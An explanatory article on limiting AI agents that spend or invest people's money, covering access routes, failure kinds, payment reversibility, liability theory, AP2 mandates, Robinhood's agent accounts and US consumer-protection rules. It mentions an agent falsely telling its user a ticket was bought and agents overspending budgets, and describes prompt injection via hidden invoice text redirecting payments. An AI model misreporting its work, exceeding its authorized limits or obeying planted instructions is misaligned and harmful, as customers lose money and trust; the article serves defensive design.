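# Limiting what AI agents can do with people's money

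## Giving software the power to spend or invest someone's money

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that acts toward a goal a person has given it. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about flights, an agent can buy the ticket. By late 2026, agents could place stock orders in a customer's brokerage account, shop with a customer's card and, where a bank allowed it, move deposits. Delegated authority is the power a customer gives an agent, within the scope the customer and the firm have agreed.

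People have long delegated authority over money to brokers, trustees and relatives, and the law imposes duties on them and lets their clients sue them. Software has no duties or assets, so when an AI agent makes a mistake, a person or company must bear the loss, and the rules for deciding which one are unsettled. Most mistakes will be small, such as buying shoes in the wrong size, but a few could empty an account. Banks, regulators and AI companies disagree about how to keep those rare mistakes from ruining a customer. Much of the disagreement depends on facts about how agents get access to the money and whether it can be recovered.

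### How an agent reaches the money

The crudest way to give an agent access to money is to share a bank username and password with it. The agent then signs in as the customer would, and the bank does not have to agree to this or know about it. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that major US banks were detecting such agents inside customer accounts, although most banks require people to log in for themselves. Detection is hard because software that uses the customer's own phone, internet address and password looks like the customer. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, told a conference panel that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted his own bank's systems would flag them (American Banker, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). One executive who spoke to Mills could not reliably distinguish an agent that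 a customer had authorized from one that had broken in.

A shared login also gives an agent far more access than its task needs. One that has the password to pay a phone bill can usually reach the savings account too. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that bankers raised the same worry about shopping agents at a November conference.

Alternatively, the firm that holds the account can provide a connection for software, where the agent identifies itself with a separate credential. The firm chooses which commands the connection accepts and can close it without affecting the customer's password. The US broker Robinhood describes such a connection in its *Agentic Trading overview*. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI agents to outside services.

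An agent can also shop with a card token, which a card network issues for the agent to use in place of the card number. The merchant never handles the real number, and the network can refuse a charge that breaks the token's conditions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how agents pay one another, uses Mastercard's Agent Pay as its example.

None of these routes establishes what the agent has permission to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives an example with two invented agents: Alice makes payments for a bank, and Bob runs the treasury of one of the bank's corporate customers. Their digital keys let them exchange an instruction and settle it. The limits on Alice's authority, the terms of Bob's delegation and the credit agreement between the two companies are on paper or in separate systems that neither agent can read during the payment. Existing controls test the thresholds each side has configured,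 but no live check compares Bob's instruction with Bob's delegation. Households face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a customer types "groceries only, no more than $150 a week" into a chat window, the bank sees a valid login but not those limits.

An agent's permissions matter as much as how it connects to the account. An agent that can only read an account sees balances and past transactions, so the direct danger is a leak of private information. Mills found that most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving toward it, and they already grant it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. An agent that proposes an action drafts the payment or order and leaves a person to send it; Robinhood, in *Put institutional power to work*, advertises trade approvals that are on by default. An agent that executes sends the order itself, so its mistakes cost money at once, whereas a read-only agent's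 misreading costs money only if somebody acts on it. A customer who taps "approve" out of habit has in effect let a proposing agent execute.

### Who is involved, and what goes wrong

Four parties have a stake in any loss. The customer owns the money. The agent provider supplies the agent, often built on a model that another company trained. The account-holding firm is the bank, broker or card issuer that carries out the instruction. The payee receives the money, and may be an honest shop, a thief or, in a stock trade, an unknown investor who sold the shares.

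When an agent makes an unwanted purchase, each party can blame another. The customer never asked for the purchase, the provider never held the money, the bank obeyed a valid instruction and the shop shipped the goods. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which deals with blockchain payments, counts this fragmented responsibility as a risk in its own right. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The provider would then be responsible for actions outside the agreed scope, and the platform that hosts the account for careless authentication or weak security. This principle is sensible, but it is harder to apply when several parties could each have stopped the same loss. If a thief tricks an agent into sending a customer's savings abroad, for example, the provider could have built a more resistant agent, the bank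 could have held an unusual transfer, and the customer could have granted narrower access.

The failures themselves come in four kinds.

An agent can misread a customer's instruction. For example, a customer who wants to sell half of their holding in one technology company might say "sell half my tech shares," and the agent sells half of every technology stock in the account.

An agent can understand a request but act on a *false belief*. Chana Schoenberger, who moderated the panel American Banker covered, imagined an agent that tells its user it has bought a plane ticket when it hasn't, leaving the user to find out at the airport.

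*Hijacking by prompt injection.* An attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or an invoice, and the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives the customer's request and the planted instructions as one body of text, with no reliable separation between instructions it should follow and other text. For example, an attacker could use white text on a white invoice, invisible to a person, to tell the agent that the supplier has changed its bank account.

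*Runaway repetition* occurs when an agent keeps repeating an action that would be harmless if done once. For example, it sends an order, gets no confirmation, and sends the order again. Each order is valid and of an ordinary size, and the software can send hundreds before the customer notices.

These failures tend to cost different amounts. When an agent misreads an instruction or acts on a false belief, the loss is usually limited to roughly the amount involved in the task, although a mistaken "sell everything" can cause a large loss in one step. A hijacker chooses the amount and has reason to choose the largest that will go through. When an agent keeps repeating an action, the loss grows until the money runs out or something stops the agent.

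### Which payments can come back

Card purchases are the easiest to undo. A US credit card holder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed, and the card issuer can recover the money from the merchant's bank. PYMNTS noted that debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Federal law protects debit users mainly against unauthorized transfers and processing errors, so a complaint about the goods depends more on the card network's rules.

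Whether a payment between bank accounts can be reversed depends largely on who starts it. When a company pulls money from a consumer's account through the automated clearing house, the network that carries most US payroll and bill payments, the consumer's bank can return an unauthorized debit for about two months. Money sent from the customer's side is much harder to recover. The sender of a wire can ask for the money back, but generally cannot compel its return once the receiving bank has accepted the payment. Instant payment networks make transfers final within seconds by design. Public blockchains have no operator who could reverse a cryptocurrency transfer.

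An executed stock order binds both buyer and seller, and exchanges cancel trades only in narrow cases, mainly when the price was clearly out of line with the market. The customer can sell what the agent bought, but only at the current market price, and bears any loss.

Even the strong rights have a weakness, because many of them depend on whether the customer authorized the payment, and a customer who gave an agent a password or card authorized at least something.

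### Why the average hides the worst case

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of $20 in a year and gets 1 percent of them wrong. If the customer recovers none of the money from those ten payments, the loss is $200. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of also losing $100,000 adds only $10 to the average yearly loss, but it raises the worst case from a few hundred dollars to about $100,000, which may be a family's savings.

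The $100,000 loss is a tail outcome, a rare result far worse than the usual error. It accounts for about 5 percent of the average yearly loss but nearly all of the uncertainty. If the routine errors occur independently, they alone give a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far a year's loss strays from the average) of about $63. Including the rare loss raises it to about $1,000.

A developer who tries to reduce the average loss will therefore focus on routine errors, because halving their rate saves $100 a year while eliminating large losses saves only $10. A customer who fears ruin would want the developer to work on the large losses instead. Ordinary testing will not correct the mistake, because a year's trial with 1,000 customers has about a 90 percent chance of ending without a large loss. A provider could run the trial honestly, publish an accurate error rate and still know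 almost nothing about the risk of large losses.

The $10 also understates how much the risk matters to the person who bears it. Economists often assume that each extra dollar matters less as a person grows richer. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a standard version of that assumption, a household with $110,000 would pay about $26 a year to be rid of this risk. That is more than twice the risk's average cost but still cheap, which is the usual argument for insurance. A million customers facing the same odds would suffer about 100 such losses a year, or $10 million in all, and a firm could cover them for $10 per customer. But it could rely on that figure only if the failures were independent. A single flaw in a model that all million customers use might cause no losses for years and then thousands in an afternoon.

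*Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes escrow and underwriting for agents' work, argues that rational users will probably give agents only low-stakes tasks when they cannot put a limit on the possible loss beforehand.

### Safety rules or liability for harm

Economists of law have long asked whether to prevent harm by rule or make somebody pay for it afterward. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard treatment, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). It names four factors that decide between the two approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

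The reasoning is easiest to follow in the companion model that Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, set out. A party spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society wants the party to choose the *x* that minimizes

*x + p(x)h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A party that always paid for the harm it did would choose exactly that. But the victim sues only with probability *q*, and the party can pay no more than its assets, *y*. What it actually minimizes is

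*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*,

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Take an agent provider that could cause $100,000 of harm, has $20,000 to its name and faces an even chance of suit. It will take care as though the harm were $10,000.

A safety rule avoids that dilution, because the party must comply whatever its assets. But the regulator in the model knows only how risks are spread across parties, not how much risk each party poses, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe parties then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little.

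Providers know how their own agents behave, and account-holding firms know what their customers hold, which favors liability over regulation. But no single firm may see enough rare, extreme outcomes to judge how often they happen. Shavell extended the model to cases where the regulator knows something about a shared risk that the parties do not. In those cases, a rule can correct the parties' underestimate of the risk.

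Rules have an advantage over liability when a provider may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, either because it is small or because the failure is widespread. Shavell (2008) notes in *liability for accidents*, a dictionary survey of the field, that individuals and firms often cause harm that far exceeds their assets. A large bank can easily repay one emptied account, but a start-up that had to repay a thousand may close.

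A provider's chance of avoiding a lawsuit depends on the size of the loss. Nobody sues over a $20 mistake, because the suit would cost more than it could recover. A customer who has lost $100,000 has reason to sue, but must still show which of several companies caused the loss. The textbook remedy is to raise damages. Shavell explains that if only half of injurers are sued, doubling what they pay restores the incentive to take care. Higher damages have no effect on a provider whose assets have already run out.

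Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, since courts and lawyers cost nothing until harm occurs. Shavell (2012) makes the same point about negligence, the rule under which injurers pay only if they took too little care. A court examines the injurer's conduct only after an accident, while a regulator checks compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed. But once a claim begins, liability is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that administering it costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Software may also have narrowed the cost gap, because a computer can compare a payment with a ceiling for almost nothing, although somebody must still check that the firm has installed the ceiling and that it works.

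The basic theory of liability concerns strangers, such as drivers and pedestrians, whereas the person an agent harms is usually its provider's customer. If customers understood a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a dangerous one, and the market would give providers the same incentive for safety that liability does. But hardly any customer could understand the risk of a one-in-10,000 event that well.

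In Shavell's 1983 model, combining liability with a safety standard is generally best. The standard should be somewhat lower than a regulator would set without liability, because the threat of being sued leads riskier parties to take more care than the standard requires. If lawsuits are too unlikely or the parties' assets too small, liability adds no incentive to take care, and safety depends on the standard alone.

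There are four competing views about AI agents that handle money. Some people want to set limits in advance on the amount, payee, asset, time or number of actions, and block anything outside them. Others want a bank, card network or agent provider to repay customers for their losses. A third group would rely on the legal duties that financial firms already have, which regulators and courts enforce after a breach. The most restrictive view is that outside agents should have no access to customers' accounts, or should act only when a person approves.

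## The case for limits set in advance and enforced outside the agent

Nobody can yet predict how often an AI agent will do something ruinous with a customer's money. Supporters of limits fixed in advance argue that this knowledge is unnecessary if the system that moves the money enforces the limit.

The household with $110,000 faces a one-in-10,000 chance each year that its agent loses $100,000. A developer might cut that chance to one in 50,000 by making the agent more reliable, but the possible loss would still be $100,000. If the household instead put $500 in a separate account and the bank refused to let the agent draw on anything else, the most the agent could lose would be $500, even if it were careless, hijacked or badly designed. The chance of failure would still affect the average loss, but not the worst case. If a million customers had the same limit and their agents shared a flaw,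 their total loss could not exceed $500 million. That is a lot of money, but a firm or regulator could calculate it before anything went wrong.

Prompt injection can override a limit typed into a chat window, but it can't override a hard limit. Ordinary software at the bank, broker or card network compares the amount with the limit and automatically blocks anything over it, whatever an attacker writes on a web page. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, applies the same reasoning. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as "a potential attacker" and requires every check to run in conventional code, even at companies that use a language model for other parts of the job.

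The guarantee fails if the agent can change the limit or reach the money another way. If a customer opens a $500 account for an agent but leaves the agent signed in to the bank's website, the agent can still reach the customer's other money. Mathematical proofs can make the limit exact, but only for money that passes through the check that enforces it.

### What each control stops

A separately funded account is the simplest control. The firm that holds the account enforces the limit by giving the agent no access to the customer's other money, such as savings. The balance caps the customer's losses only if the account cannot borrow or be refilled automatically. With an overdraft, a margin loan (money a broker lends for buying shares) or an automatic top-up, the agent can lose more than the customer first put in.

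A cap on each action is more familiar than a cap on the total, but it gives little protection against repeated actions. If a bank's only limit is $100 per payment, an agent stuck in a loop that pays every ten seconds can send $36,000 in an hour. A cumulative cap limits the total over a period, so a cap of $500 a week would block the sixth $100 payment. The bank, card issuer or broker can enforce either kind of cap, and US brokers already run automatic checks on orders under the market access rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010.

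Cumulative caps are harder to run because somebody must keep a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. A first purchase of $70 is within the limit, but a fourth purchase could exceed it even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. If the agent uses several shops, none of them sees the total. EMVCo, the body through which the large card networks set technical standards, has drafted a shared layer called Intent Services, where payment firms could register a customer's instructions and look them up later.

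Spending caps don't restrict where the money goes. A hijacker wants to send it to an account they control, so a bank that pays only payees the customer has approved removes most of the reason for the attack. The list of approved payees has to be narrow, because an online marketplace may count as one payee while hosting thousands of sellers, one of whom could be the thief. A shop that sells gift cards is also a risk, since a hijacker could use it to turn the customer's money into something close to cash.

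In a brokerage account, the equivalent is a list of approved assets, which the broker enforces. The list can exclude products that may lose more than the customer invested. It can also exclude thinly traded shares, because an attacker who already owns such shares can profit by tricking agents into buying them and driving up the price. A list of approved payees would not catch this, because the money leaves the customer's account through an ordinary trade.

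An expiry date limits how long the agent's authority lasts. Whoever checks the payment also checks the date, so permission to buy a concert ticket is useless to a thief who finds it a year later. Revocation lets the customer end the authority early, usually by closing the agent's connection or deleting its card, and the firm holding the account then refuses further instructions. Revocation doesn't help until somebody notices a problem, and it cannot reverse a settled payment. Signed permissions are harder to revoke than cards, because a copy stays valid until it expires unless everyone who checks it also checks a list of cancelled permissions.

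A firm can also hold any payment above a threshold until the customer approves it on a screen the agent does not control. A large loss then requires a human mistake as well as a software one. But an agent could split a $900 payment into nine of $100, either because an attacker told it to or because a shop bills items separately. The threshold should therefore also apply to the running total.

### One purchase through AP2

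Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and the current version is 0.2. AP2 turns a customer's permission into signed records called mandates. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The firms that handle the payment check the payment mandate, which covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. Each mandate has an open form, which sets conditions, and a closed form, which commits to one purchase.

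The signatures are digital. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the document, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives the example of a $199 purchase under a $200 limit at a shop called Demo Merchant. Suppose the customer is buying running shoes and does not want to sit through the checkout. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps for this kind of purchase.

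The agent first drafts the two open mandates and repeats back what it thinks the customer wants. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that must run on conventional code without a language model, then displays the terms. In this example, the terms are a maximum of $200, payable only to Demo Merchant, for the order that the linked checkout mandate describes. The customer approves with a fingerprint or something similar, the trusted surface signs both mandates, and the customer can then leave. The mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's secret key. The payment mandate in the example expires after an hour.

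The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout, which fixes the contents and the price. The agent then signs closed versions of both mandates with its own key. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code computed from the document that changes if even one character is altered. If anyone swaps in a different cart or attaches the payment to another order, the hashes will no longer match.

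Next, the agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the customer's card details. The provider confirms the signatures, checks that $199 is within the range and that Demo Merchant is on the list, and issues a payment token. It may also pass the mandate to the card network, which must run the same checks. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, whose software compares the cart with what the customer allowed and starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to that checkout, and the processor and merchant both return signed receipts.

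If the shoes had cost $201, the credential provider would have had to refuse the token, even if the agent was sure the customer would not mind the extra dollar. If a merchant or credential provider cannot tell whether a purchase meets the conditions, it can ask the customer to approve the finished cart. When the customer is present from the start, they approve the closed mandates directly and the open ones are unnecessary.

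Version 0.2 of AP2 has some weaknesses. An open mandate for one $200 purchase could in principle pay for several, each within the limit. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until the previous attempt has been rejected, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the one participant the protocol treats as untrusted. A credential provider could close the gap by recording which mandates it has already honored. For repeat purchases, a mandate can set a frequency, a maximum number of uses and a total budget, and whoever checks the budget must add up everything the agent has spent under that mandate.

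AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign in the customer's place, and the published example includes a provider's key. When the provider signs, merchants and banks have to trust its claim that the customer agreed.

Limits also need unambiguous units. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, and its full example writes $200 as 20000, but a shorter sample in the same document gives a maximum of 100.50. A payment firm whose software read 20000 as dollars would enforce a limit of $20,000 instead of $200.

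AP2 started with card payments. Real-time bank transfers are on its roadmap, although its documentation already includes a sample that uses x402, a protocol associated mainly with digital currency. The best-developed protection therefore covers the payments that customers can already reverse most easily.

### Verifiable Intent and card tokens

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a companion to AP2. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure login standards, says AP2 standardizes how a customer's consent is defined and communicated, while Verifiable Intent standardizes how a bank, network or merchant can verify it later. If a customer disputes a charge, the card issuer can examine the signed limits without relying on the agent provider's private logs.

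The proof is a chain of signatures from the card provider to the customer to the agent. Each link specifies the key that may sign the next, and each party sees only the details it needs. The project's own description, reproduced in the open-source directory Ecosyste.ms, separates limits that software can enforce at payment, such as amount and payee, from descriptive fields such as product name, brand and color. This division suits the problem of rare, large losses quite well, because a $200 limit at one shop prevents an agent from emptying the account, even though the agent can still buy the wrong shoes.

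Limits of this kind work only if many companies check them. Mastercard published Verifiable Intent as open source, and Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explained that transferring ownership would keep AP2 from being tied to one platform. The FIDO Alliance is now using both as the starting point for specifications, in a working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. Rival networks have a reason to cooperate because a merchant is unlikely to install a different checking system for every card.

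A card token restricted to one agent needs less cooperation, because the card networks already run the system that enforces the restriction. A thief who copies the token cannot use it outside the conditions the network has recorded. According to Legal Context Protocol, a third-party guide, in Mastercard's version the agent is registered first, and a changing security code is sent in the standard card fields, so merchants need no new software.

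The network usually receives the merchant's identity and the amount of a charge, but not a list of the items bought. A token can therefore enforce "no more than $150 at this supermarket," but enforcing "groceries only" requires the merchant to check the items.

### Budgets for agents that use other agents

An agent planning a trip might give the flights to one sub-agent and the hotel to another. The current version of AP2 does not cover this kind of delegation, which can let total spending exceed the customer's cap. If a customer gives an agent a $500 limit and the agent starts three sub-agents, each with a copy of that limit, the four can spend $2,000 between them. If each of the three starts three more in the same way, 13 agents can spend $6,500.

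Budget inheritance prevents this by deducting a sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget. When the flight agent pays $300, the parent's remaining budget falls to $200, and the hotel agent can spend no more than that. The total stays within $500 however many agents there are. The firm that holds the money, or a wallet service between it and the agents, must track the spending. It must also be able to identify each sub-agent's parent, or it will treat every new sub-agent as an unrelated agent with a fresh budget.

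The parent agent can divide the money beforehand, for example into $300 for flights and $200 for the hotel. This is easy to check, but the hotel agent may have to turn down a $220 room while the flight agent holds $60 it does not need. A shared pool avoids that waste, but one faulty sub-agent could drain it before the others start. A sensible arrangement might be a shared pool that caps each sub-agent's spending below the total.

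Shared pools also create a timing problem. Suppose $100 remains and two sub-agents each ask to pay $80 at almost the same moment. If the software checks the balance for both requests before it records either payment, both pass and the agents spend $160. Reservation of funds solves this by checking the balance and setting the money aside in a single step, so that the second request finds only $20 available. The software approves a new request for an amount *a* only if

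*S + R + a ≤ B*,

where *B* is the budget, *S* is the money already spent and *R* is the money reserved for payments still under way. If the payment succeeds, its amount moves from *R* to *S*. If it fails, the software releases the money. Hotels do much the same when they place a hold on a guest's card.

Reservation also limits runaway retries. The amount of an unconfirmed payment stays reserved until the firm learns whether the payment went through, so each retry uses up more of the budget and the loop ends at the limit. However, money can stay frozen for a payment that never took place. Releasing it on a timer would be risky because the original payment might still go through later, so the software has to check with the bank first.

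### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood already uses some of these controls. In May 2026, it began letting customers connect outside agents to a dedicated trading account that holds only the money they move into it (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can trade only in that account, but according to Robinhood's overview, it can see the account numbers, balances, positions and transactions in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. The separate account therefore protects the rest of the customer's money but not the information about it, which a hijacked agent could pass to someone planning to impersonate the customer.

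A provider can limit an agent by choosing which commands it can use. In June 2026, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten commands, which covered looking up accounts and prices and simulating, placing or cancelling orders for shares. None sent money out of the account, so a hijacker would have had to profit through a trade. Agents could buy shares but could not bet on a fall in price. The simulation command returns useful warnings about an order, but they are not hard limits. Robinhood has said that it will add options and futures, and its disclosures warn that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment. If agents gain access to those strategies, losses could exceed the account balance.

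Robinhood warns that an outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. On that wording, the safeguard depends on an instruction to the agent, which a hijacker might override. For the agents it has since built into its own app, Robinhood (2026) introduced a setting that requires the customer to approve each trade. The setting is on by default, but the customer can turn it off. The company also plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

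A Robinhood customer can disconnect an agent with one tap and gets a notification of every trade. But the company cautions that strategies run by AI may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time," so the disconnect button is most useful when a mistake unfolds slowly.

Robinhood's agent credit card shares less information with the agent. The agent gets a virtual card with its own number and a spending limit that only the customer can change. By default, the agent has no access to the main card number or any other Robinhood account information. Customers can choose to approve each purchase, and they can delete the virtual card without cancelling the main one.

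In its trading terms, Robinhood tells customers, "You assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents," and disclaims responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions. According to the launch announcement, support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, but Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit outside agents. A customer who loses money within the limits can therefore get an explanation, but the terms do not promise repayment.

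By late September 2026, according to Robinhood, more than 150,000 customers had opened agent trading accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account each day, far more than a person could review, although many would be simple price requests. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the built-in agents would reach millions of users, who could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

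A month later, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). He said trading by agents was accelerating but gave no volume. Dividing the assets by September's count of accounts gives an average of roughly $1,700 per account. This suggests that most customers are experimenting with modest sums, though a few could still have moved in their life savings.

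### Blocked purchases and badly chosen limits

Hard limits block good transactions along with bad ones. A traveler whose flight is cancelled at midnight may want an agent to buy a $900 seat before it sells out, and a $500 cap would block the purchase. A daily limit on trading could stop an agent from selling a stock as its price collapses. An agent that can spend only $20 at two shops saves its owner little work.

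Better design can make some of these refusals less harmful. The bank can send a blocked payment to the customer for approval, which helps if the traveler is awake and has a phone at hand. A broker can cap purchases more tightly than sales, although a hijacked or confused agent could then sell everything. Supporters of limits also point out that wrongly blocking a payment usually causes a delay, while wrongly allowing one can cost a family its savings.

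How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a disaster is. The household in the earlier example would pay about $26 a year to be rid of its risk. Suppose it values the time and annoyance of each wrongly blocked payment at $1. A cap that removes nearly all of the risk is then worth having if it wrongly blocks fewer than about 26 of the household's 1,000 payments a year. If the chance of disaster were one in 1,000, the household should accept up to about 260. The objection is therefore strong when disasters are very rare and the limits block many legitimate payments, but much weaker against a cap that ordinary spending never reaches. A family whose biggest weekly shop costs $180, for example, gives up almost nothing by setting the limit at $400.

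Customers may also choose their limits badly. Someone who finds refusals irritating may pick a high limit, or raise it after the first blocked purchase and forget to lower it. Losses are too rare for people to learn from experience. In AP2, the agent also drafts the mandate that is supposed to restrain it, so a hijacked agent could propose a $2,000 limit and a long list of payees. Only a customer who read the trusted surface carefully would notice.

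Even a badly chosen limit can prevent most of a large loss. If the family that needed $400 sets a cumulative cap of $2,000, it risks more than it had to but still avoids 98 percent of a $100,000 loss. Firms can also make limits easier to lower than to raise. A decrease could take effect at once, while an increase could require a day's wait and confirmation on a device the agent cannot reach. Neither an impatient customer nor a hijacker could then quickly raise the limit while losses were mounting.

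Customers who never open the settings get the firm's default limit. A broker tends to earn more when its customers trade more, and Robinhood's terms make customers bear agents' trading losses, so the company has little direct financial reason to set a strict default. It still turned trade approval on by default for its own agents, perhaps because one well-publicized disaster would cost it more than many abandoned trades.

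## The case for making the bank or the agent's provider repay losses

Reimbursement is a duty or promise to repay a customer's loss. The main argument for it is that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should pay for that loss, because they will then choose suitable controls without a regulator designing them. For example, a broker that had to repay customers for their agents' losses would want to find the right limit and keep adjusting it.

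Suppose a bank's customers lose $10 million a year in large thefts caused by agents, and the bank must repay all of it. Holding an agent's first payment to any new payee for an hour would prevent $5 million of those losses and cost $2 million in staff time and annoyed customers, so the bank adopts the hold. Another check would save a further $1 million but cost $3 million, so the bank leaves it out. The bank can estimate all four figures from its own claims. A regulator would need them to write an equally good rule, and would need new ones whenever thieves changed their methods.

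Repayment also avoids two weaknesses of lawsuits in Shavell's model: some injurers cannot pay, and some victims do not sue. A large bank can repay a $100,000 loss in full, and a customer with a right to repayment can claim it by phone. If nine in ten customers claim, the bank takes as much care as it would to avoid a $90,000 loss.

The United States has some experience with this approach. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for retail banks, credits a 1978 law on electronic payments with giving people the confidence to move from cash and checks to debit cards. The card networks later went further than the law required by promising cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorized charges, because they thought this would encourage people to use cards.

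### Bank transfers and debit cards

The 1978 law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, applies it through Regulation E, which covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account.

If a thief uses a lost or stolen card or password, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. The CFPB's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits that share to $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, and to $500 if they take longer. In the CFPB's example, a customer learns on Monday that a card is gone but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer bears $50 of Tuesday's loss and $450 of Thursday's, which reaches the $500 limit. If the thief had taken $600 on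 Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer would bear only $150.

If a customer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, there is no cap on their liability for later losses that a report would have prevented. For example, if a thief takes $300 a week from someone who never reads their statements, the customer's liability for the early losses stays capped, but they may have to bear the full loss from every payment after the 60 days.

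The caps on liability protect customers very well against ruin. Someone who loses $100,000 and reports it the next day bears $50 of the loss. But the caps apply only to unauthorized transfers, which the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* describes as transfers that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit.

The definition has an exception that matters for agents. It excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other way into the account. The exception lasts until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. An official comment applies it to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and makes the consumer "fully liable." Another comment protects the consumer if a thief got the card or password through fraud or robbery.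 Depending on which comment fits, the customer who lost $100,000 could bear $50 of the loss or all of it.

Some of the largest losses fall outside these rules. State commercial law governs wire transfers, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. If the bank and customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorized it. Regulation E also excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell regulated securities, so it doesn't protect a customer whose agent loses heavily on a trade.

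### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50 or the amount the thief obtained before the cardholder notified the issuer, whichever is less. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, the cardholder owes nothing when a stranger orders goods online with only a card number.

However, the definition of unauthorized use is narrower for credit cards than for bank transfers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), use is unauthorized only if the user lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. Apparent authority is what an outsider could reasonably infer from the cardholder's behavior. Suppose a customer links a card to a shopping agent and privately tells it to spend no more than $100. If the agent places a $400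 order, the shop sees only a working card and an agent the customer has connected to it. The agent had no actual authority to spend $400, but it may have had apparent authority, depending on state law.

A cardholder has the right to dispute a charge for goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed, whether or not the agent had authority to make the purchase. Goodwin points out that the merchant usually bears the loss in these disputes.

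### The wrong item, the broken budget and the hijacked agent

*New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) gives the example of an agent that mistakenly orders 260 chicken nuggets with a customer's debit card. It is hard to call the purchase a theft, because the customer gave the agent the card number for shopping. The customer also received the nuggets, and so may fail the "no benefit" test. Lande raises one argument for the customer, that the provider obtained the card number by fraud if it led the customer to believe the agent would not do such things. That argument seems weak against an honest provider whose product made a mistake.

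A credit card gives the customer a better chance of recovering the money, but only if the shop did something wrong. A restaurant that delivers the 260 nuggets an agent ordered has done nothing wrong. Goodwin describes a subtler mistake, in which an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler could argue that the agent was implicitly authorized to buy only a usable ticket. Goodwin expects many disputes over details that nobody thought to mention.

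Suppose the customer allows $150 for groceries and the agent spends $600. This closely resembles the case in the official comment of a family member who exceeds their authority. If the comment applies to software, the customer bears the whole $600, whether the agent used a debit or credit card. The rule is reasonable for families, since a parent knows better than the bank whether a teenager can be trusted with a card. It makes less sense for agents, because the provider knows far more than the customer about how often its agent ignores a budget.

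In the hijacking case, an attacker hides instructions in an invoice, and the agent sends $8,000 to the attacker's account. The customer could argue that the transfer was unauthorized because the thief initiated it through the agent, had no authority to do so, and gave the customer no benefit. The bank could argue that the agent initiated the transfer using access the customer had knowingly given it, so this is another case of an agent exceeding its authority.

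The official comment on fraud only partly helps the customer. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, discusses a consumer whom a thief tricks into handing over access. Under the plain wording of the exception, the consumer has "furnished" the access and must bear the loss, but under the official interpretation, the consumer does not bear it. The CFPB took the same position in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* in 2021. In a hijacking, though, the thief tricks the agent rather than the customer, who gave access to a genuine company for an honest purpose.

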